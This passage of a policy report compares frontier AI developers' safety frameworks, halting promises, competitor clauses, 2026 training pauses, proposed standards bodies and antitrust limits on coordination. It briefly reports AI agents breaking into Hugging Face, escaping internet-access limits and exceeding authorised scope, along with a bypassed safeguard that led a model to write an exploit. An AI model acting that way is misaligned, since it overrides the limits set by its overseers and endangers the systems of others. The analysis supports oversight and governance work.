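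Anthropic mainly requires disclosure. Its reports must cover any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already reported on. At a minimum, this includes models doing fully autonomous research on a large scale. If Anthropic identifies such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It also recommends that every developer of the most advanced research systems restrict its insiders' use of them, including the chief executive's.

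OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber abilities. Its practice has since broadened. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. The company also monitors all internal use that involves tools. These rules would apply to the model in the science graduate's case even if OpenAI never sold it, but they mainly address what a model might do by itself.

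### Releasing the weights

Publishing a model's weights changes the science graduate's case more than any other decision. Harrow can apply its limit of one successful attack in a hundred only to its hosted service. If it published the weights, anyone could get the tripled success rate that testers found, and Harrow could not withdraw the model.

OpenAI says that releasing a model's weights may require a new assessment, in which testers should fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Google DeepMind allows itself to accept less security than it recommends if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Anthropic's thresholds mention weights only as something to protect from theft or tampering. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, so it has had less need for a rule about releasing weights.

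Business models probably explain much of this difference, and Meta's recent history offers a partial test. Meta built its earlier strategy on downloadable Llama models but released Muse Spark as a closed product, as *Life After Llama* describes. It published its broader framework together with a safety report on Muse Spark. The closed release makes stricter promises easier to keep because Meta can filter and monitor what people do with the model. Meta might also have changed its view of the danger, and the timing fits both explanations.

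Commercial interests explain less of the difference over cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar coding products, yet OpenAI has two cyber thresholds and Anthropic has none. A better explanation may be that the two companies differ on how bad a harm must be for their frameworks to cover it. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and uses separate documents to address the lower thresholds set by laws such as SB 53. A cyberattack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would count as severe under OpenAI's framework but might not be catastrophic in Anthropic's sense.

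Other differences are only in name. "AI self-improvement", "automated R&D" and "ML R&D" all refer to AI R&D automation, and OpenAI's "persuasion" covers much the same risks as Google DeepMind's "harmful manipulation". The word "critical" is more likely to mislead. Google DeepMind's critical level for CBRN weapons corresponds roughly to OpenAI's High, since both concern attackers with limited means. In biology, Google DeepMind's "critical" level refers to help for a novice, while OpenAI's refers to a new kind of weapon or a fully automated laboratory.

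## When developers promise to stop, and what rivals' conduct changes

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing a model whose safeguards were not ready. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced the promise with a list of steps the company plans to take on its own, a more demanding list of steps it thinks every frontier developer should take, and a narrow promise to delay that depends on what its rivals do.

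### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's plans for itself are close to its recommendations for the whole industry on known chemical and biological weapons. It plans to keep its existing protections and expects, but doesn't guarantee, that it will meet the industry recommendation. The two differ more on AI R&D automation. On its own, Anthropic plans to log all critical work on its models, have AI systems search the logs for signs of sabotage or theft, and pursue ambitious security research. Under its much stricter industry recommendation, developers would need a strong argument that no user, thief or malicious employee could cause a catastrophe with the model, even with the backing of a leading state. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

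An appendix contains what remains of the promise to stop. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, it covers three situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
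- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses the threshold for AI R&D automation. If Anthropic had trained Harrow-4, which tripled a novice's chances of success with a biological weapon, the appendix would not require the company to delay for that reason alone.

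The appendix also makes no promise for the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless. It promises nothing when the evidence is unclear either, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Under OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard, by contrast, uncertainty triggers requirements.

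Anthropic relies on procedure rather than a promise to delay. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but continues partly because rivals pose that risk anyway, it must publish a comparison with those rivals, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to continue. If the risk from rivals is a major reason for continuing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve.

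### Roadmaps and risk reports

The rewrite also introduced two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments, but it grades its progress in public and says it will try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of becoming at least as good at finding ways past its chemical and biological filters as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounties on its biological filters. Most frameworks do not offer goals specific enough to fail, as this one was, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

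Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, setting out how dangerous it thinks its models are after safeguards. It must say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution looks small beside that of rivals' models. On misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case for safety into eight claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and lists ways the case could be wrong. Readers can therefore disagree with a particular step. Outside review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a researcher would need to judge the risk.

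Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Rewords the AI R&D threshold; states that Anthropic may pause even when the appendix does not require it |
| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, 26 May | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, 8 July | Redefines the AI R&D threshold; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions; guarantees fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

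The changes to the AI R&D threshold matter most here, because that threshold determines when the promise to delay applies. Under the February text, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 pace into one. The July text instead compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help. If progress in recent years was faster than the 2018–2024 average for reasons other than AI's help, the July threshold is harder to cross.

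### Reasons and objections

Anthropic said capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the safeguards required at later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites RAND, a research organisation, which describes its own highest security standard as "currently not possible".

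Not all of these reasons support dropping a promise to stop. Ambiguous tests are a reason to add safeguards early, as Anthropic did in 2025. If a required safeguard had proved impossible, the old policy would have led to a long pause. The case for the rewrite therefore depends on the claim that a long pause by one careful company makes the world less safe, because less careful companies would then set the pace of development. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

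Critics objected mainly that people had relied on the promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original announcement, which said that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety work falls behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also write that the old policy contained a commitment to pause. An Anthropic employee replied in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The employee conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

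The reply is right about the company's power to revise its policy, but it is weaker on what people could expect. The first version's exception for rivals covered an emergency caused by a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, which is very different from a competitor with weaker filters. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credited the company with admitting the change before a release forced it to. He still thought it had broken promises that people had relied on for important decisions, and he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

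Mowshowitz also cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks voluntary self-governance has largely failed if Anthropic does not follow its own recommendations for the industry even while it is ahead. This objection is partly met in the appendix, where Anthropic promises to act along those lines when it has a clear lead and a highly capable model. The objection still applies to less capable models and to any lead that Anthropic cannot prove.

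### The other developers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the halting conditions of the other four companies as they stood in 2025.

| Developer | Deployment | Development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No release at "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Safeguards required during development at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind | Halting condition present | Halting condition present |
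| Meta | No release at "high" | Stop at "critical" if Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| xAI | Halting condition present | None found |

Google DeepMind and Meta have since revised their frameworks, and both now make release depend on the risk that remains after safeguards. xAI was not on the Future of Life Institute's list of developers that had weakened or voided pledges to pause, but METR had found no promise to halt development in xAI's framework.

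OpenAI's 2025 framework has the most explicit competitor clause of the four. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether similar organisations adopted similar ones. That statement is broader than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't specify what event would justify a change or limit how far the change could go.

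Under Meta's 2025 framework, rivals' conduct could also affect whether Meta had to stop. The framework required Meta to stop if its model was in the "critical" category, but under the uniqueness test, a rival's release could take the model out of that category. The test has much the same effect as a competitor clause, but without the public announcement that OpenAI's clause requires.

Management normally makes the final decision at all these companies, and Anthropic is unusual in also giving its board and Trust a vote. SB 53 requires large developers to publish changes to their frameworks, but a company that uses a competitor clause already in its framework may not need to change the text.

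### Harrow and a rival

Suppose Harrow has one rival, Calder, also invented. Both have models they cannot yet make safe, and each must stop or go ahead. For each outcome below, the first number is its value to Harrow and the second is its value to Calder, counting both safety and commercial position.

| | Calder stops | Calder goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow stops | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Harrow goes ahead | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

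Both prefer that both stop. But if Calder goes ahead, Harrow does better by going ahead too. Let p be the probability, in Harrow's view, that Calder will stop. Stopping is then worth 3p to Harrow, and going ahead is worth

2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p,

so Harrow should stop only if p is greater than one half. Two developers that both sincerely want to stop can therefore both continue, each waiting for evidence about the other.

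Stopping becomes less likely as the number of rivals grows. If stopping is only worthwhile when everyone stops, and Harrow gives each of four rivals an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Harrow therefore goes ahead, although it would have stopped if it had only one such rival. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has the same weakness, because it no longer applies if even one competitor is careless.

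A conditional promise can help with these payoffs because it raises each side's confidence in the other. It cannot help if going ahead alone is worth 4 instead of 2, because each side then does better by going ahead whatever the other does, and neither has reason to believe the other's promise without inspection or a penalty. According to Fudan University, Anthropic's proposal for a wider pause takes this form, with well-resourced laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under effective verification.

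Verification conflicts with secrecy. When METR studied how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing the causes of the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions withhold some of the evidence that rivals would need before they could safely stop.

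Competitor clauses can also spread a bad decision. Suppose attackers get past Harrow's and Calder's safeguards in 1 attempt in 100, and a third company releases a similar model whose safeguards fail in 10. Calder relaxes its limit to 8, which is still stricter than the third company's. Harrow relaxes to 7, which is stricter than both. An attacker who tries each model once, with independent chances, used to succeed against at least one of them with probability

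1 − 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 12 per cent,

and now succeeds with probability

1 − 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.93 ≈ 23 per cent.

Each company stayed more protective than the one it followed, yet together they nearly doubled the attacker's chance of success. OpenAI's requirement that a change not meaningfully increase overall risk should prevent this, if OpenAI applies it strictly and considers what others are likely to do next. Anthropic's clause about better safeguards could spread improvements instead, though the company promises only to try.

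The argument from rivals' conduct is also much stronger for misuse than for misalignment. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the least protected model, so Harrow's filters may achieve little while an equally capable unfiltered model is on sale. But a rival's carelessness does not reduce the chance that Harrow's own model sabotages its overseers, and if both companies control their models poorly, either model could cause that disaster.

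### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical cyber abilities, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. On 18 August, it announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, after another agent got round limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

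OpenAI's framework explains the pause in early August better than it explains the later decisions. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold. The later decisions followed incidents and worrying behaviour, and the 2025 framework has no threshold for misalignment. It does require safeguards to withstand a model's attempts to undermine them. That rule might apply to GPT-6.1 Astra, but a model can exceed its instructions without defeating any safeguard.

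Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said that no incident had caused the training delay and that the company had acted "proactively".

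Twenty days earlier, Anthropic had declared its AI R&D threshold met. It based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on current models, according to its filing with the US financial regulator, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* gives a similar account. Zinner adds that Anthropic did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

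For months it had been unclear whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed it. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied progress 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Whether a promise to delay based on this threshold takes effect could therefore depend on a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement.

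The declaration cannot have caused the training delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The appendix could still have required the delay if Anthropic expected to have a highly capable model soon and had clear evidence that no competitor was close, but Anthropic did not give that reason. Amodei (2026) describes the company's actions as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and since April the policy has allowed pauses that the appendix does not require. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up speed for safety, but does not show much about whether its framework makes it do so.

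Tech Trenches, a critical blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can tell when the delay ends. It accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also cites Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic gave up more in the spring, without announcing a pause, than in the autumn.

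Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, with exemptions for safety and security work. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The policy divides its safeguards in the same way, with modest ones for Anthropic alone and stricter ones for all developers.

Amodei's essay calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. This promise does not depend on what rivals do, but it includes no threshold or test. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how he would discover that he was wrong, and asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined.

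## The 2026 plans for a common standards body

Harrow and Calder, the invented rivals who would each stop if the other did, need someone to inspect them both. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation that could do part of that inspection by testing every leading developer's models before release.

### Hassabis's proposal

The proposal followed a dispute in June, which the South African news site TechCentral describes. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed a safeguard on Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. Anthropic said they had only asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that it found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote an exploit. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then placed Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 under export controls. Anthropic argued that less capable rival models could do the same, but it had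 to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had followed no rules or protocol.

Hassabis wanted a published test to replace this kind of improvisation. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates US brokerage firms under government oversight. The US government would back the AI body, and developers would provide most of its funds. The Straits Times quotes Hassabis as saying that the body would need the money to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for large-scale tests. Independent technical experts would hold the majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

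At first, developers would voluntarily hand over their models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for deception and other risks from AI agents. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. This would apply to open and closed models from any country, but start-ups and academic projects would be exempt.

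A compulsory test would change safety frameworks more than any agreement since Seoul, because a body that passes or fails models would have to decide how much uplift is "significant". The Frontier Model Forum's members have never agreed on this, and each developer now sets its own thresholds and chooses its own baseline.

The body would also have to decide within thirty days, which is probably too little time for a laboratory trial like the one Anthropic supported. It would therefore have to rely mainly on quick tests, despite their ambiguity, or on results from the developer.

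The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, although Elon Musk of xAI called it only "a good starting point for discussions". TechCentral points out that Hassabis did not explain how a US body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The threat of losing the US market would mean little to a company that lets anyone download its model weights. The plan would also leave the government's export powers intact. The R Street Institute, a think tank, had called the June order "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any model or company.

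Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objected to the voluntary stage. He argued that similar international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because countries that ignored them faced penalties.

### Amodei's preference for a federal agency

Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that somebody should test frontier models, but he wanted the government to have the final say. In June he had proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the legal power to block unsafe models.

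His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps, which the law firm Holland & Knight summarises. First, outside evaluators from organisations such as METR would work inside each developer with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors do in large banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. A model with a certain ability would have to meet stated safety requirements before its developer could continue work on it, and the limits might also cover training compute and the use of AI to improve AI. The third step was coordination with non-democratic governments, subject to verification.

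Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation based on the programme. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists the outline's five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, and a pace of development tied to safety. The speed limit is the wait of 60 to 90 days described earlier.

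InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing. If a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, the authorities could block its training or deployment. States could set stricter rules than the federal ones, and a company that obeyed the rules could still be liable for the harm it caused.

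Suppose Harrow uses Harrow-4 only internally, to write the training code for Harrow-5. Hassabis's standards body would not see Harrow-4 unless Harrow planned to release it. Under Amodei's plan, Harrow would have to assess the risk before training Harrow-4, let evaluators watch the work, and wait two or three months before using the model to work on Harrow-5. Amodei's plan would therefore do much more about misalignment and AI R&D automation, where harm can start inside the company. But it needs an act of Congress, while Hassabis's body could start work as soon as a few developers agreed.

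Some politicians think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic started to turn Hassabis's idea into an organisation in September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. According to Stan, they had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, had already told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring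 to the US drug regulator.

The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan lists its reported tasks as setting standards for tests before release, setting standards for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. ETV Bharat adds that SAFA would create practical benchmarks for the three companies' existing public safety commitments and help developers test their models. Such benchmarks could make it much easier to tell whether a company has kept a commitment, but they would not show whether the commitment was strict enough.

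The companies had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government already has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but ETV Bharat reports doubts in the industry about its expertise and funding. If SAFA did the testing, every model would get the same examiners and methods. But testing would cost far more than writing standards, and the examiners' salaries would depend on the companies whose products they judged. Certified auditors would be cheaper for SAFA, but they would face a similar conflict of interest if developers chose and paid them, and two auditors could apply the same standard differently.

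Without the government, SAFA would also lack FINRA's legal backing. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency must approve its rules. A developer could decline to join SAFA. Stan notes that the reports did not set out any enforcement powers. SAFA could perhaps withhold a certificate or publish a failed test, but that would matter only if customers, insurers or governments cared about the result.

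As of early December 2026, SAFA still appears to be only a plan. OpenAI has confirmed only that it is working with the other two companies on Hassabis's idea. The name, tasks and timetable come from The Information's unnamed sources, and Stan writes that The Next Web had not verified them. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, a former White House science adviser, in their search for a chief executive, while Stan mentions only that a working group had considered several well-known figures. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reviews the industry's actions between 12 September and 2 December and mentions essays and a White House accord, but no new standards body.

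### The White House Accord and the Paris call

Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump promised to name someone to oversee it.

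The Paris call followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Governments have published slightly different lists of who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The call was open to new endorsements, which probably explains the added countries but not the missing company.

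| | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway; Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom on the Dutch list |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia; Sakana AI on the Canadian list |
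| Main duties of companies | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | Disclosure of known risks, outside evaluation where appropriate, shutdown mechanisms, incident sharing |
| Legal enforcement | None | None announced |
| Notable absences | Microsoft, Amazon | United States, China, Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. The accord mainly concerns what each company does internally, so Meta could sign it while rejecting common standards. The Paris signatories agreed to a joint project, a shared framework for evaluation and risk management supported by common technical standards, and to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format.

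The Paris text emphasizes misuse, including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and risks from autonomy and misalignment, including loss of control. In December 2025, only three of twelve frameworks listed misalignment or loss of control, so the text is broader than most of them on this point. It does not mention manipulation.

Its promises are weaker than this list of risks might suggest. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company with few such arrangements might not have to add any. The promise of shutdown mechanisms is firmer and covers training and internal use, which Hassabis's test would miss. But it applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it does not cover copies of a model that other people have downloaded. It also does not specify when a developer must use the mechanism,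 so Harrow could install a fully working one and still have no halting condition.

In another clause of the call, the signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". If a government recognised a standard written by SAFA, that promise would commit OpenAI and Anthropic to following it, along with Microsoft and Mistral, which have no reported part in planning SAFA.

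*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and that it sets no shared risk limits. Libnanews found no timetable or sanctions in the French government's announcement. The outlet also reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said states could monitor models in different ways, which makes common limits less likely. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, although his government did not sign. BetaKit questions how effective the declaration can be without the United States and China.

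Amodei welcomed the White House Accord, but according to InfoCom he argued that a single company breaking its voluntary promises could endanger the public.

### Agreeing on tests and agreeing on pace

Competitors who make agreements have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal regardless of the companies' reasons. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

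Suppose Harrow and Calder adopt the same test for biological risk and publish their results. Each still decides when to release its models, and customers can see whose models are safer, so the agreement might even increase competition. Now suppose they agree that neither will train a larger model before next June. Customers would have to wait for better products, and neither company could win customers by working faster. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a limit on output, in which case a safety justification would be unlikely to make it lawful.

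An agreement not to release any model that fails a common test falls between these cases, because it sets a quality standard but would also delay some products. A court would probably ask whether the test measured a real danger and whether companies outside the agreement could take the test on fair terms.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a proposal in November that is much closer to an agreement on pace. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that he wants developers to commit to common limits on capability, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a defined standard. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities p₁,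 p₂, and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Rivals could compare this number fairly easily if they used the same text, divided it into tokens the same way, and kept it out of their training data. However, perplexity measures general ability rather than any particular danger. Later training or better tools can also make a system more dangerous without changing the underlying model's perplexity. Pachocki also wants to use other measurements, which would have to cover such changes.

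Limits like these would address the problem that Harrow and Calder face, because each could stop, knowing that the other had promised to stop at the same point. They are also the kind of agreement that draws the most suspicion under antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful coordination would need government support, and in a footnote he mentioned mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions.

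US officials have shown little interest in a waiver. An analysis on Mondaq quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC): "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already allows some cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Their predecessors under President Biden took a similar view. Jonathan Kanter said legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it, and Lina Khan said existing laws contain no exemption for AI.

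In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies did it properly. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks closely resembles that kind of sharing. Companies planning a new kind of cooperation can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge the plan. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety.

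Agency guidance explains how an agency intends to use its own discretion, so it cannot stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing, although a court might find it persuasive. Holland & Knight also finds that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the legal risk of some joint research and standards work, offers only partial protection.

Mondaq advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly, limit exchanges of sensitive commercial information, and keep making their own decisions. If SAFA followed that advice, it could define a common test and let Harrow and Calder decide separately what to do with the results. That would carry less legal risk, but each company would still be watching to see whether the other stopped. A statute could require both to wait, and they would then be obeying a law rather than making a private agreement. This is a practical reason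 for Amodei to want his waiting period in legislation.

### Separate responsibility and the charge of a cartel

Mark Zuckerberg rejects a common body. ETV Bharat reports that Meta favours decentralised oversight, in which each company is responsible for the safety of its own products and no public or private organisation governs them all. Jensen Huang of Nvidia calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve and thinks regulation could slow innovation.

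There is a reasonable case for this view. A developer knows its models and customers better than an outside body does, and it can change its tests in a week without waiting for a committee. If no outside body certifies its models, it also cannot cite a certificate to defend a harmful release. Meta can hold this view and still acknowledge the danger. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called in November for urgent progress on safety and doubted that humanity could control "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

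Separate responsibility works best when a company bears the consequences of its own mistakes. But a biological attack may harm people who never bought the product, and the damage may exceed anything the company could pay. Zuckerberg's approach also doesn't deal with attackers who turn to a careless rival's model.

Another objection is to the companies that would write the common rules. In September Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but said the real argument was about who drafts the rules, who has a say in them and who benefits. Cohere later signed the Paris call, where governments and smaller companies had a part in the common framework, so his objection seems to be about who controls the standards.

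According to Ya Libnan, David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. A $10 million audit would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 10 per cent for one with revenue of $100 million. Sacks also said that the leading developers mostly sell a single family of models, while other businesses may build many small, specialised ones and would have to pay for each.

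Hassabis's exemption for start-ups and academic projects addresses part of this, as would limiting the rules to the most capable models, which SB 53 does. But exemptions can leave some risky models uncovered. Axios, in an article reprinted by Ya Libnan, notes that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of their protections. A start-up might also lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

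Open-weight developers would also struggle to fix flaws found after release, which TechCentral expects Hassabis's plan to handle through a managed process. Anthropic could quickly fix a hosted model, but Mistral could not repair copies of a model that people had already downloaded. A tester might therefore reasonably demand more of an open-weight model before release. That would be fair if the test measured what an attacker could do with the weights, but it could also protect companies that sell hosted models from competition. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, disputes the premise and argues that broad access makes AI more secure.

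The strongest replies to Gomez and Sacks concern how a standards body makes its decisions. Hassabis would give independent experts a majority on the board and include representatives of open-source developers. The three companies planning SAFA could adopt the same rule, publish the tests at a price small developers can afford, and let rejected applicants appeal. TechCentral makes a separate complaint that African governments would have no voice in a body that could decide which models reach their countries.

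## The 2026 agent intrusions as a test of the shared threat models

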